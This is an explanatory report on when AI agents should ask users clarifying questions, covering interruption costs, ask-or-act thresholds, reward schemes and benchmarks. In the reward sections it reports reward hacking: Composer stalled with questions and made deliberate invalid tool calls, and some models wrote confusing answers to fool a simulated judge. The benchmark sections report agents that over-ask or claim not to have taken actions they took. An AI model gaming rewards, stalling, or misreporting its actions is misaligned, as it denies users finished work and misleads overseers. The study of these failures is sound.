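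The models predicted the current level correctly 73% of the time for one employee and 64% for the other. Always choosing each employee's most common level would have been right 53% and 37% of the time. When Horvitz and Apacible tried each employee's model on the other, accuracy fell to 28% and 32%, worse than that simple guess. A model trained on three people did better, at 55% and 66%. Even the personal models might be less accurate on a new day, because the test moments came from the same recordings as the training data.

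A developer could collect similar data without cameras. Computer activity alone gave 64% and 60% accuracy. *BusyBody*, by Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, describes a system that occasionally asks users how interruptible they are and learns from their answers. It makes sense to stop asking once the estimates are good enough.

### When the user is busy or away

An agent's idle time adds to c only if it delays something the user needs. If the agent pauses at noon while preparing a report that the user will read the next morning, an hour's wait does no harm. But if the user needs the report at one o'clock, the delay may matter more than all the other parts of c. An agent that can do other work while it waits may avoid the delay.

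A busy user presents a different choice, since the agent can interrupt now or hold the question for a better moment. Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, analyse a compromise in which the system waits until the user is free, but only up to a time limit, and then interrupts anyway. If the user is equally likely to become free at any moment, the system should keep waiting as long as:

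cost of one more minute's delay < extra burden of interrupting a busy user / average minutes until the user is free

They also examined the computer logs of 113 Microsoft employees over three working days. The employees had set their own rules for what counted as busy, based on which program was open and whether people were talking nearby. Their 4,803 busy spells lasted 43 seconds (0.72 minutes) on average. In the customer-table example, interrupting mid-task adds 1.5 minutes to c. Dividing 1.5 by 0.72 gives about 2.1, so the agent should wait even if each minute of delay takes two minutes of the user's time.

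But the length of busy spells varies greatly from person to person. In the 2003 recordings, one employee's busy spells averaged 21 seconds, while those of the other, a software developer, averaged 202 seconds. For someone like the developer, waiting is worthwhile only if each minute of delay loses less than about half a minute.

### How far the office findings apply to agents

All of these studies predate today's AI agents, and supervising an agent is different from answering emails. A user who is watching the agent work has no other task to return to, so c may be little more than the half minute it takes to answer. A user who has handed over the job and moved on to something else is more like the office workers. So is someone running several agents, who also has to remember which job the question is about.

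The experiments also required people to respond immediately, while an agent's question can often wait. And the agent is asking about something the user wants done, unlike the supervisor who asked about hot dogs. That could make the question less annoying, or more annoying if the user thinks the agent should have known the answer. Someone who works with agents every day will face their questions for months, but Mark and colleagues tested people for only about 20 minutes at a time and couldn't say whether they would adapt to interruptions or become more stressed.

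The general findings seem more likely than the exact figures to apply to agents. Developers can expect that a question's timing will affect how annoying it is, that users will differ, and that measuring time will miss some of the strain. To get their own figures, they could randomly choose whether to deliver each question immediately or hold it until a break, then compare how long users take to resume their other work. They could also ask a few users how stressful the session was.

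### Three small questions at one break

If returning to work accounts for most of c, several questions asked together can share that cost. Suppose the agent has three minor questions about the customer table:

| Question | Chance the default is wrong (p) | Loss if it is wrong (L) | Average loss without asking (pL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which date format should the table use? | 10% | 12 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
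| Which phone number should stay if two records differ? | 20% | 7 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| Should the summary include inactive customers? | 25% | 4 minutes | 1.0 minute |

Asking all three questions prevents an average loss of 3.6 minutes. Each question takes half a minute to answer, and every interruption adds another 2.5 minutes if it comes mid-task or 1 minute if it comes at a break.

| How the agent asks | Total burden | Label for each question |
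|---|---|---|
| Separately, mid-task | 3 × 3.0 = 9.0 minutes | Avoidable |
| Separately, at three breaks | 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 minutes | Avoidable |
| Together, mid-task | 2.5 + 1.5 = 4.0 minutes | Avoidable |
| Together, at one break | 1.0 + 1.5 = 2.5 minutes | Necessary |

In this example, grouping the questions and waiting for a break together change all three labels, but neither is enough on its own. The questions and the risks stay the same.

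A judge should check that each question is worth the time it takes to answer and that the questions together are worth the interruption. If the agent is going to interrupt anyway, a fourth question adds only half a minute, so it would be worth including if it prevented an average loss of 0.6 minutes. Dividing the 2.5 minutes by three and comparing each question with its 0.83-minute share would wrongly exclude it.

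Grouping works only if the agent can delay the first question without harm. If it has already formatted half the table by the time the third question comes up, the answer about dates is less useful. Some questions also depend on earlier answers, so the agent can't ask them all at once.

### Using the price to choose between asking and acting

The estimate of c also helps an agent decide whether to do something the user hasn't requested. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar without asking, whichever had the highest expected value.

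Suppose an agent notices that the addresses in the customer table are in different formats. If the user wants them standardized and the agent leaves them alone, the user loses 10 minutes doing it by hand. If the agent standardizes them and the user didn't want that, undoing it takes 30 minutes. Asking takes 3 minutes either way. The agent should leave the addresses alone if the chance that the user wants the change is below 30%, ask if it is between 30% and 90%, and standardize them if it is above 90%.

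If c rises to 6 minutes, the range for asking shrinks to between 60% and 80%. Above 7.5 minutes the range disappears, and the agent should act without asking when the chance is above 75% and otherwise do nothing. An error in c can therefore cause unwanted actions as well as too many or too few questions.

LookOut's users could set the two thresholds themselves. The program also waited longer before offering help with long emails, because Horvitz had found that people spent more time reading them before they were ready to schedule anything.

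### Limiting the number of questions

A developer who can't estimate c well may prefer to limit how often the agent asks. Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, tested language models that could get clarification on only 10%, 20% or 30% of their inputs. To choose which inputs to clarify, their method has the model write a clarifying question for each one and simulate ten user replies. It then groups replies that mean the same thing. The more evenly the replies are spread across the groups, the higher the input's priority.

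For each limit, the table shows the models' improvement as a share of the improvement from clarifying every input. Choosing inputs at random would, on average, achieve a share equal to the limit.

| Limit | Answering questions (GPT-3) | Translation (GPT-3) | Judging whether one sentence follows from another (Llama 2 7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 13% | 24% |
| 20% | 29% | 21% | 24% |
| 30% | 49% | 24% | 15% |

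When limited to 30% of the questions, the method got almost half the benefit on question answering but did worse than random choice on translation. On the sentence task, raising the limit from 20% to 30% made the results worse. The models tested are old. Another model, which had access to the possible meanings, wrote the clarifying questions and answers, so the test measures only how well the method chose when to ask.

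A limit on the number of questions is easy to explain to users, and it protects them from an agent that greatly overestimates how uncertain it is. But it ignores how many questions are worth asking in a given job. Suppose an agent faces 100 decisions and may ask about ten. If 20 of the decisions justify a three-minute question, the agent has to guess on ten that it should have asked about. If only four do, an agent that uses its whole allowance asks six questions that are not worth the interruption.

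A limit on questions also makes labelling harder, because the judge has to compare the question with others the agent could have asked and decide whether it was among those most worth asking.

### Giving the model a price

The alternative is to tell the model what each question costs and let it decide how many to ask. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a small model, Gemma 2 9B, to do this. For each query, it could answer directly, give answers for several possible meanings, or first ask one clarifying question. Its instructions included a price per question, α, and a price per word of the final answer, β. Its score was:

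reward = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words

Accuracy is scored from 0 to 100, so a question with a 20-point penalty is worth asking only if it is expected to raise accuracy by more than 20 points.

In training, one copy of the model played the assistant and another played a user who knew what the query meant. For example, a question about how many national basketball championships Louisville has won could refer to the men's team or the women's. The researchers generated many conversations with different penalties for asking a question, then found the course of action with the highest average reward across all the meanings of each query. They trained the assistant on the best conversations that followed that course, and repeated the process three times. Averaging over the meanings prevents the model from learning to guess "men's" just because one simulated user meant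 that.

On these general-knowledge queries, the trained model asked less as the price rose. Berant and colleagues also tried two larger models that had only instructions and no special training:

| Share of conversations with a question | Price 0 | Price 2 | Price 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 55% | 43% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructions only | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, instructions only | 34% | 30% | 22% |

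Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often when the price of a question was higher. Gemini 3 Flash asked less often, as it should, and newer models may respond better still, but a developer should check how a model responds before relying on a price in the instructions.

Training also raised the average reward on ambiguous queries about financial documents. The trained model scored 54.3, while the untrained model scored 45.5 when it always asked, 42.4 when it always answered directly, and 33.0 when it reasoned about the prices before choosing. The trained model also adjusted sensibly to prices it hadn't seen in training.

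Berant and colleagues assume that someone supplies the price, and an estimate of c can be used to set it. If a completely wrong result wastes 60 minutes and asking takes 3, the price is 3/60 of the accuracy scale, or 5 points. If the wrong result wastes only 6 minutes, the price is 50 points. The developer therefore has to adjust the price to the stakes as well as to how busy the user is.

A model can ask the right number of questions overall and still ask many of them on the wrong queries. When the price of asking rose from 0 to 20, the trained model often changed its decision about whether to ask. Only 49% of those changes were the best choice for the query on the general-knowledge set, and 58% on the financial set.

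## Turning the labels into training rewards

Berant and colleagues gave their model a fixed penalty for every question and used no labels. A developer who has already collected labels may prefer to train on them, rewarding the agent for each question labelled necessary and penalizing it for each one labelled avoidable. Whether this works depends on the standard used to label the questions and on the reward the agent gets when it doesn't ask.

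### Training on hindsight labels

Let R be the reward for a correct result, g the bonus for a question labelled necessary and k the penalty for one labelled avoidable. As before, p is the chance that the agent's default is wrong. Assume for now that the user's answer always leads to a correct result.

An agent that asks gets R. Under the hindsight standard its question is necessary only if the answer changes the result, which happens with probability p, so on average asking earns

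R + pg − (1 − p)k

An agent that guesses is right with probability 1 − p. It gets no bonus or penalty, because there is no question to label, so it earns (1 − p)R. Asking therefore pays only when

p > k / (R + g + k)

With R, g and k all set to 1, the threshold is one third. For the user with the customer table, it was 5%.

| Chance that the default is wrong (p) | Reward for asking | Reward for guessing | What the agent learns | What serves the user |
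|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.04 | 0.98 | Guess | Guess |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.90 | Guess | Ask |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.80 | Guess | Ask |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | Ask | Ask |

At p = 20%, an agent trained this way guesses every time, although the wrong defaults waste four times as much of the user's time as the questions would. The developer may not notice, because the agent's question precision goes up. The agent now asks only when p is above a third, so at least a third of its remaining questions change the result.

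A smaller penalty would help. With R and g at 1, setting k to about 0.105 lowers the threshold to 5%, but that value suits only tasks with the same stakes. For the records without a backup, where asking was worthwhile at any probability above one in 2,000, k would have to be about 0.001.

It is simpler to express the reward in minutes. A correct result adds L, the loss it avoids, and every question subtracts c, whichever label it would get. Substituting R = L, k = c and g = −c into the formula gives the correct threshold, c/L. The reward then no longer depends on the labels, but the developer can still use them to estimate p and to check the trained agent.

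*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) uses a reward of this kind in a shopping game. A scripted user has one object in mind, such as a jacket, and the model can ask about an attribute, such as brand or price, or name an object. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and each question subtracts 0.1. Right and wrong answers differ by 2 points, so a question that reveals the right object raises the expected reward when p is above 0.1/2, which by coincidence is also 5%.

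Their best method trained only a small add-on that chose between a question and an answer, both written by a frozen model. In over 99% of its decisions, the add-on followed the rule of asking whenever more than one object was still possible. That rule is correct with this penalty for asking, since p is already 50% with two equally likely objects. But p is never between 0 and 50% in this game, so the game can't show what the agent would do at 20%.

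Even a correct penalty for asking questions did not always produce the right behavior. Khebour and Krishnaswamy also tried GRPO, a common training method that compares several attempts at the same task. In one of five training runs, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 conversations. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed two or more. This may be partly because GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, so it can't separate a useful question from a redundant one in the same attempt.

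### Foresight labels, and labels that are wrong

Foresight labels remove the problem in the table. A question asked at p = 20% now counts as necessary every time, so with all three rewards at 1, asking earns 2 and guessing earns 0.8. At p = 2%, the question always counts as avoidable, so asking earns 0 and guessing earns 0.98. The agent learns to ask above 5% and guess below it. The exact penalty hardly matters if it is at least 5% of the reward for a correct result.

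Random annotation errors do fairly little harm with these rewards. Suppose annotators wrongly label a share e of the questions at p = 20% as avoidable. The average reward for asking is then 2 − 2e, which is still more than 0.8 as long as e is below 60%. At p = 2%, annotators would have to label about half of the pointless questions as necessary before asking became the better choice.

Hindsight labels can be seen as foresight labels with a very high error rate. At p = 20%, hindsight labeling marks 80% of worthwhile questions as avoidable, which is above the 60% limit.

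*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a more general result on noisy rewards. It defines J as the share of correct attempts that the checker accepts minus the share of incorrect attempts that it accepts. When J is above zero, noise mainly slows learning and doesn't change where it ends up. This result doesn't cover hindsight labels, because it assumes a checker that scores every attempt, and a question label gives no score to an agent that stays silent. With hindsight labels, 20% of the questions at p = 20% are labeled necessary and only 2% of those at p = 2%, so J is 0.18, but the agent still learns to guess.

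Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous than random ones. If a test author never lists backups as a gap, every question about backups lowers the agent's reward, and it learns not to ask about them. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse the related case of a checker that accepts wrong answers. They show when reward can rise while correctness falls, and that the training data is generally not enough to reveal the errors. They propose auditing some of the answers separately and using the results to correct the training. For question labels, someone could reread a random sample of sessions, including some where the agent asked nothing.

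### PPP: charging for the user's effort

*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* describes a scheme called PPP (productivity, proactivity and personalization), which scores a question by how hard it is to answer, not by whether the answer changed the result. The researchers rewrote precise coding and research tasks as vague ones, cutting the coding tasks from an average of 194 words to 11, and had a language model play a user who knew the full version.

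| Effort | What the question requires of the user | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Repeating something from the full task description | +0.05 if all the questions are of this kind |
| Medium | Thinking about it, then saying "I don't know" | −0.1 per question |
| High | Consulting documents or inspecting code | −0.5 per question |

If the full description includes an instruction to archive duplicates, a question about archiving them is labeled low effort, even if the agent was already going to archive them. The agent therefore isn't penalized for confirming its plan, as it would be under hindsight labels. But if the description doesn't cover backups, a sensible question about them incurs a penalty of 0.1.

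PPP also counts silence as a burden when an agent gets a vague task, asks nothing and guesses wrong. It rates the session as high effort because the user has to find and correct the mistake. A silent guess that happens to be right adds no burden.

That kind of rule can't fix hindsight labels unless the penalty is very large. If a wrong silent guess carries an extra penalty s, the threshold for asking becomes k / (R + g + k + s). With R, g and k all at 1, s would have to be 17 to lower the threshold to 5%. In PPP, the rule may also have had little effect on training, because the published formula keeps the total reward between 0 and 1. A session that fails completely already scores 0, so no penalty can lower it.

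The researchers trained a 36-billion-parameter model with all three parts of the reward, then with some parts removed. These are the results on vague coding tasks, where the model had to find the functions that needed changing:

| Rewards used in training | Task score | Low-effort sessions | User's preferences followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.6 | 43.7% | 69.1% |
| Task only | 56.8 | 42.5% | 57.4% |
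| Task and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8% | 94.2% |
| Task and effort | 55.5 | 87.2% | 47.3% |
| All three | 56.3 | 75.6% | 89.3% |

Training with the task reward alone gave the best task score, but only by half a point, and it didn't reduce the user's effort. Training with all three rewards produced a much higher share of low-effort sessions, with almost no loss in the quality of the work. The fully trained model asked at least one question on every vague coding task, up from half before training, and still rarely asked when the request was precise.

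A smaller test compared penalties and bonuses:

| Scheme | Questions | Good questions | Share that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.65 | 2.39 | 51% |
| Penalties only | 0.81 | 0.72 | 90% |
| Penalties and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 93% |

Penalties alone made the agent look much more selective, but it also asked 70% fewer good questions. Adding the small bonus brought some of them back. A developer who tracked only the last column would have missed most of the drop in good questions.

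PPP then tested its agent on people, which is unusual. 33 participants with programming experience worked through 100 coding tasks with each of three agents. The PPP model got an average overall rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the same model before training and 3.79 for GPT-5. Participants thought it asked about the right number of questions in 79% of sessions, and often complained that the other two asked too few.

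The training didn't transfer perfectly from simulated users to people. The PPP model had asked simulated users very few high-effort questions, but it asked people more of these questions than the other agents did. Some participants found its questions excessive or generic, and said it went in circles when they couldn't supply a detail. It solved 71% of the problems, against 70% for the untrained model, so its higher ratings probably reflect how it communicated. The participants could also see the full problem description and the correct fix, so they were better informed than most real users and more like the simulator.

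### Paying the agent to find the gaps

The training experiment on HiL-Bench discourages silence more strongly. Trinh and colleagues gave the agent +0.3 for each question that hit a listed gap and −0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, then added a final reward equal to the share of gaps it had asked about. In a task with four gaps, an agent that asks one exact question about each earns 4 × 0.3 + 1 = 2.2, while an agent that asks nothing earns 0, even if it guesses all four correctly.

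This strongly encourages asking. Each new gap adds 0.3 plus a quarter of the final reward, or 0.55 in all. A question increases the reward on average if its chance of hitting an open gap is above 0.1/0.65, about 15%, so an agent that misses five times for every hit still gains.

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, on 120 tasks and tested it on 30 others, doing this separately for database and programming tasks. Elfeki and colleagues report that Ask-F1, which combines the precision and recall of the model's questions, rose by 28 percentage points on the database tasks and 17 on the programming tasks. The model also solved more tasks. Training on one kind of task improved its questions on the other, which suggests that it learned more than the habits of one domain.

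The scheme seems fairly robust to errors in matching questions to gaps. The matching model wrongly rejects about 9% of relevant questions, which lowers the average reward for a relevant question from 0.3 to about 0.26, before counting the final reward. Wrongly accepting irrelevant questions would matter more, because if the model accepted over a quarter of them, asking them would increase the agent's reward on average.

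There are two larger concerns. Every task had at least three gaps, so the training never included a complete request, where the agent should ask nothing. The reward also has no term for finishing the work, so by the formula an agent could ask about every gap, hand in nothing and still earn the maximum. The trained model evidently didn't do this, since it solved more tasks.

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, put a direct price on answering too soon. They removed details from medical and mathematical questions and gave a model judge a checklist of what was missing. Until the last turn, the agent gets:

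- −2.0 for answering
- −0.8 for a question about nothing on the list
- 0.8 for a question that covers some of the list
- 1.0 for a question that covers all of it

On the last turn, a correct answer earns 1.0, a wrong one −1.0, and yet another question −2.0.

A small model trained this way got 62% of the incomplete questions right, up from 33%. It had obtained every missing detail before giving 68% of its answers, up from 21%. But this scheme scores even a pointless question much higher than an early answer, and this affected how the model handled requests that were already clear. On a separate set of tasks, the untrained model answered every clear request directly. The trained model did so 62.5% of the time, and a second version, trained to correct users' false claims, did so only 50% of the time. These percentages would fit a set of just eight clear tasks, so the size of the drop is very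 uncertain, though the reward would be expected to cause a drop.

Zhao and colleagues describe this as a cautious bias that developers can tune according to how burdensome interaction is. Developers could add complete requests to the training data and reward the agent for answering them directly.

### Composer's questions

Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, ran into the opposite problem with its Composer model. Cursor trains Composer partly on real users' reactions. It collects billions of tokens from their sessions, turns their responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release. Each cycle takes about five hours, so users may get several new versions a day.

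Part of Composer's reward depends on the edits it makes to the user's code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was never penalized for code it hadn't written. Composer's developers want it to ask when a prompt is ambiguous and to avoid editing too eagerly, but a quirk in the reward meant that nothing pushed the model back towards editing. The share of responses containing edits would have kept falling steeply, but the team caught the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward, and the behavior stabilized.

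Cursor hasn't published the numbers, but a simple version shows how this can happen. Suppose an edit that the user keeps earns 1, an edit that the user rejects earns −1, and a turn that ends in a question earns 0. If p is the chance of rejection, editing earns 1 − 2p on average. Once p is above 50%, asking earns more than editing, and an irrelevant question earns as much as a useful one.

Composer had already learned to avoid low rewards in a similar way. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer then learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail, because discarded examples could not lower its reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

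Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing what the developers wanted, is harder to get away with when the users are real people trying to get work done. That may be true in the long run, but real users didn't prevent this case, because the reward only reflected their reactions to edits they received. The developers found the problem by separately tracking the share of responses with edits. Question precision might not have revealed it, because a model often has a real reason to ask about the edits it considers risky.

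### Scoring every option

An agent trained on hindsight labels asks too little because the labels penalize a question that confirms the agent's default, but not adopting the same default without asking. Composer asked too much because its reward penalized a bad edit, but not a question asked in place of the edit. In both cases, the developer scored only one of the two options, and training moved the agent towards the other.

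A sound scheme has to score three things: the questions, the assumptions the agent makes instead of asking, and the work it leaves undone.

| Scheme | Charge for a pointless question | Charge for a silent assumption | Charge for unfinished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight labels | Yes, and for useful questions that confirm the default | Only if the result is wrong | Yes, no reward for a result |
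| Khebour and Krishnaswamy | Yes, 0.1 for every question | Only if the result is wrong | Three questions at most |
| PPP | Only if it is hard to answer | Only if the result is wrong | Yes, no reward for the task |
| HiL-Bench training | Yes, 0.1 | Yes, the agent loses the reward for that gap | None |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes, 0.8 | Yes, 2.0 for answering early | Yes, 2.0 for still asking at the end |
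| Composer, before the fix | None | Only if the user rejects the edit | None |

It is acceptable to penalize an agent for not asking only when its result is wrong, provided that every question carries the same penalty and the loss assigned to a wrong result is realistic. Penalties measured in minutes work this way and give the right threshold for asking. If the developer adds a further penalty for questions that only confirmed the default, the scheme also needs a penalty for not asking that applies even when the agent guesses correctly. HiL-Bench has such a penalty, and CIGAsk includes a reward term that depends on whether the model asked for clarification, separate from the reward for its final answer.

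*Reasoning While Asking* (2026) guards against stalling by rewarding good clarification only when the final answer is correct, so an agent can't earn this reward from questions alone. The paper argues that the rule will also encourage questions, because a direct answer will fail when information is missing. That holds for tasks like those in HiL-Bench, where guessing almost never works. But at p = 20%, a direct answer succeeds four times out of five, so the agent needs some other reason to ask.

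A reward scheme can also fail if it doesn't subtract what the agent would have achieved without asking. Deng and colleagues rewarded a question for how much the user's reply increased a model's confidence in the user's true goal. When they instead rewarded the level of confidence after the reply, a question was rewarded for things the agent already knew. Clarifications per task nearly doubled, to 2.4, and the success rate fell to 12.8%, lower than with no clarification.

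In *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026) found that a flat penalty for every interaction with the user reduced the user's effort but could also make the agent worse at its tasks, because it explored less. They replaced it with a narrower penalty for turning to the user twice in a row without gathering information in between. They also trained the model on examples of good planning. Without their penalties, a small model's share of actions involving the user rose from 21% to 38% in one game and from 29% to 87% in another.

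In those games the agent interrupts the user by submitting an answer for checking, not by asking for missing information, so the finding may only partly apply to questions. It does suggest that penalizing an agent for turning to the user teaches it how often to do so, but not how to find things out by itself, which it may have to learn separately.

### Simulated users in training

All the agents in this section except Composer learned from simulated users, and of these only PPP was then tested on people. Simulators affect both how realistic the conversation is and the threshold at which asking a question is worthwhile.

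The derivation assumed that an answer always leads to a correct result. If the user's reply supplies the missing fact only with probability a, a question avoids an average loss of apL rather than pL, and asking is worthwhile when p is above c/(aL). In Zhou's planning sessions, 43% of human replies and 7% of simulated ones left out the needed fact. At those rates, the threshold for the customer table would be 8.8% with people and 5.4% with the simulator. An agent trained on the simulator would therefore ask slightly too often, or far too often if people also found its questions harder to answer.

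In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to handle shop and booking requests, then tested them with sentences in the simulated user's replies replaced by "[inaudible]". When each sentence had a 40% chance of being replaced, one agent trained on complete replies succeeded on 41.2% of the shop tasks, down from 53.9%. Training with incomplete replies from the start didn't reliably help.

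Asking more questions didn't help either. In the booking tasks, warning the agent that replies might be incomplete made it ask five times as often when information was missing, but success changed by less than two points. Rewarding the agent for recovering the missing information also failed, because the agent recovered it too rarely for the reward to influence training. The agent did better when the training method compared turns from different attempts in which it had and lacked the same information. On booking tasks with incomplete replies, this raised the smaller of two models' success rate from 72.0% to 76.8%. Like Khebour and Krishnaswamy's results, this suggests that an agent learns more when each decision gets its own credit.

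A model can learn to exploit a simulator that also assigns its reward. In one of the games that Yao and colleagues used, models learned to write long, confusing answers that caused the simulated judge to reveal the solution or award points for wrong answers. Their scores dropped sharply when a different model was the judge. A developer can check for this by testing with a different simulator from the one used in training, as Yao and colleagues did, but the two simulators may share weaknesses.

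Using feedback from real users avoids these problems but introduces others. Cursor's rewards were noisy and needed large batches of sessions. Most of its feedback currently arrives within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks, with users returning only every few hours. Feedback will then be rarer and cover finished work. That should make it harder for an agent to gain by stalling, but it could also make silent assumptions harder to penalize, because a user who approves the work may never learn which choices the agent made without asking.

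## Finding the questions an agent never asked

When an agent makes a choice without asking, there is no question to label. By labeling the questions it did ask, we can therefore measure what share of them were necessary (its question precision), but not what share of the necessary questions it asked (its question recall).

Suppose 30 of an agent's 100 tasks each need one question. The agent asks 20 questions, of which 16 are necessary. The developer trains it on the labels, and on the next 100 similar tasks it asks only five questions, all necessary.

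| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 20 | 5 |
| Necessary questions asked | 16 | 5 |
| Question precision | 80% | 100% |
| Necessary questions the agent did not ask | 14 | 25 |
| Question recall | 53% | 17% |

The developer can see only the first three rows, and precision has gone up. But if every necessary question is like the one about the customer table, each one the agent doesn't ask wastes a net 9 minutes on average, while an unnecessary question wastes at most 3. The total loss has risen from at most 138 minutes to 225.

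A test author who planted the 30 gaps could calculate recall directly, but nobody has such a list for ordinary work.

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) describes a model much like the trained agent in this example. On research tasks that could require clarification, Qwen3.6-Max asked about one question every 14 tasks (0.07 per task). Those questions scored 94.7% and 89.5% on two measures of how well they resolved the ambiguity, so a reviewer who read only the questions would have thought the model was very good at asking. Yet it completed only 12.3% of the tasks correctly. Some of those failures may have had causes other than unasked questions.

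### Noticing a gap without asking about it

An agent may fail to ask because it didn't notice that anything was missing, or because it noticed and guessed anyway. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tried to distinguish these explanations using 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has a different answer for each film version. Ten models answered the questions, and in a separate test they judged whether each one was ambiguous.

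| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions it asked about when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognize ambiguity but don't show it. The third column weakens that conclusion, because a model that also calls most clear questions ambiguous is poor at telling the two apart. The researchers also told the models to answer, which may have discouraged questions, and the models are now old. But the gap between the second and last columns is too large for poor recognition alone to explain.

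Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made most of them ask even less often. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate of asking fell from 4.9% to 2.4%. An agent usually has many files to read, and these may make a request seem clearer than it is.

When an agent using a tool guesses a missing detail instead of asking, the guess can be hard to spot. For *Learning to Ask* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), ten volunteers wrote 1,000 requests for real online tools. Of the requests with a problem, 56% left out information the tool needed. If a user in London asks "How is the weather today?", an agent may fill in New York, and the tool then returns a normal forecast for the wrong city.

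To build their test, NoisyToolBench, Wang and colleagues introduced such problems into clear requests. When key information was missing, GPT-4o asked the expected question 52% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 10% and o3-mini never. When told to check for missing details before each tool call, they asked it 90%, 80% and 78% of the time, respectively. Without asking, o3-mini still made the right call in 16% of cases. Wang and colleagues credit its reasoning, but some of those calls were probably lucky guesses, which would have passed a check of the results.

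### Models that ask too much

Not every model asks too few questions. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 6,120 short dialogues in which a simulated user replied to a clarifying question. The model was supposed to answer if the reply was precise or the user refused to say more, and to ask again if the reply was vague, contradictory, false or off-topic. The table shows how often four of the models made the right choice.

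| Model | Precise reply (should answer) | Refusal (should answer) | Vague reply (should ask again) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96.6% | 72.9% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.2% | 40.7% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7% | 14.5% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8% | 35.6% | 94.8% |

Qwen usually answered too soon, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked another question 63% of the time even after a precise reply. Some of those extra questions may have been reasonable, since a request such as "Help me write a report" leaves more than one detail unspecified.

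Luo and colleagues also report that models answer prematurely more often as a dialogue gets longer, but their figures don't establish this. Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.4% on the first turn and 38.0% on the second. The paper separately gives the model's accuracy on second turns as 71.2%, and 53.4% × 71.2% is 38.0%. The same multiplication closely fits all ten models, so the second-turn score seems to require the right choice on both turns. Such a score would fall with every turn even if the model's decisions stayed equally good.

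In a more recent example from engineering, *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), an agent turned written briefs into design problems for a program to solve. Letting it ask questions corrected all six of its remaining misreadings, but it also asked 45 questions about briefs that were already complete.

The researchers then allowed questions only about items the agent had tagged as assumed. That removed the questions about complete briefs but lost three correct results, because the agent didn't ask about items it had tagged. So even an agent that records its assumptions may not act on them. The researchers suggest requiring the agent to resolve every assumption that would change the design, but they haven't tested this and warn that it could bring back needless questions.

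### Testing both errors with paired tasks

A test can detect both unnecessary questions and missing ones by giving the agent pairs of nearly identical tasks. *AgentAbstain* contains 263 such pairs in 42 simulated work environments. In one task of each pair, the agent has what it needs and should go ahead. In the other, one detail of the request, the data or the tools is different, and the agent should ask for clarification or refuse. A pair for the customer table might be "archive any duplicates" and "deal with any duplicates".

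The agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random can't average more than 25%. For tasks that involve changing something, a program checks the log for the critical action, a model judge reads the final message, and the two checks have to agree.

Across 17 models, agents acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and correctly held back on 59.1% of the others. On average, they handled both tasks in a pair correctly 45.7% of the time.

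| Model | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Both tasks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |

The top two models had almost the same score but different weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only one of the 17 models that was better at holding back than at acting. A developer should therefore look at both abilities before deciding whether to encourage or discourage questions.

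The stakes made little difference. The judge classified 63.0% of replies as refusals when the task involved changing something, and 62.0% when it only called for a report. When the reason to stop came up during the work, 74% of the failures happened after a tool result had shown it to the agent, so lack of information wasn't the main problem either.

The final messages were also unreliable. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it didn't take the critical action but never explained why. In another 2.6%, it took the action and then either told the user it hadn't or asked for clarification.

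The test is a limited measure of question recall because it counts refusals as well as questions, and only two of its eight categories are about missing or ambiguous instructions. Like HiL-Bench, it also concentrates on clear-cut cases.

### Auditing runs without questions

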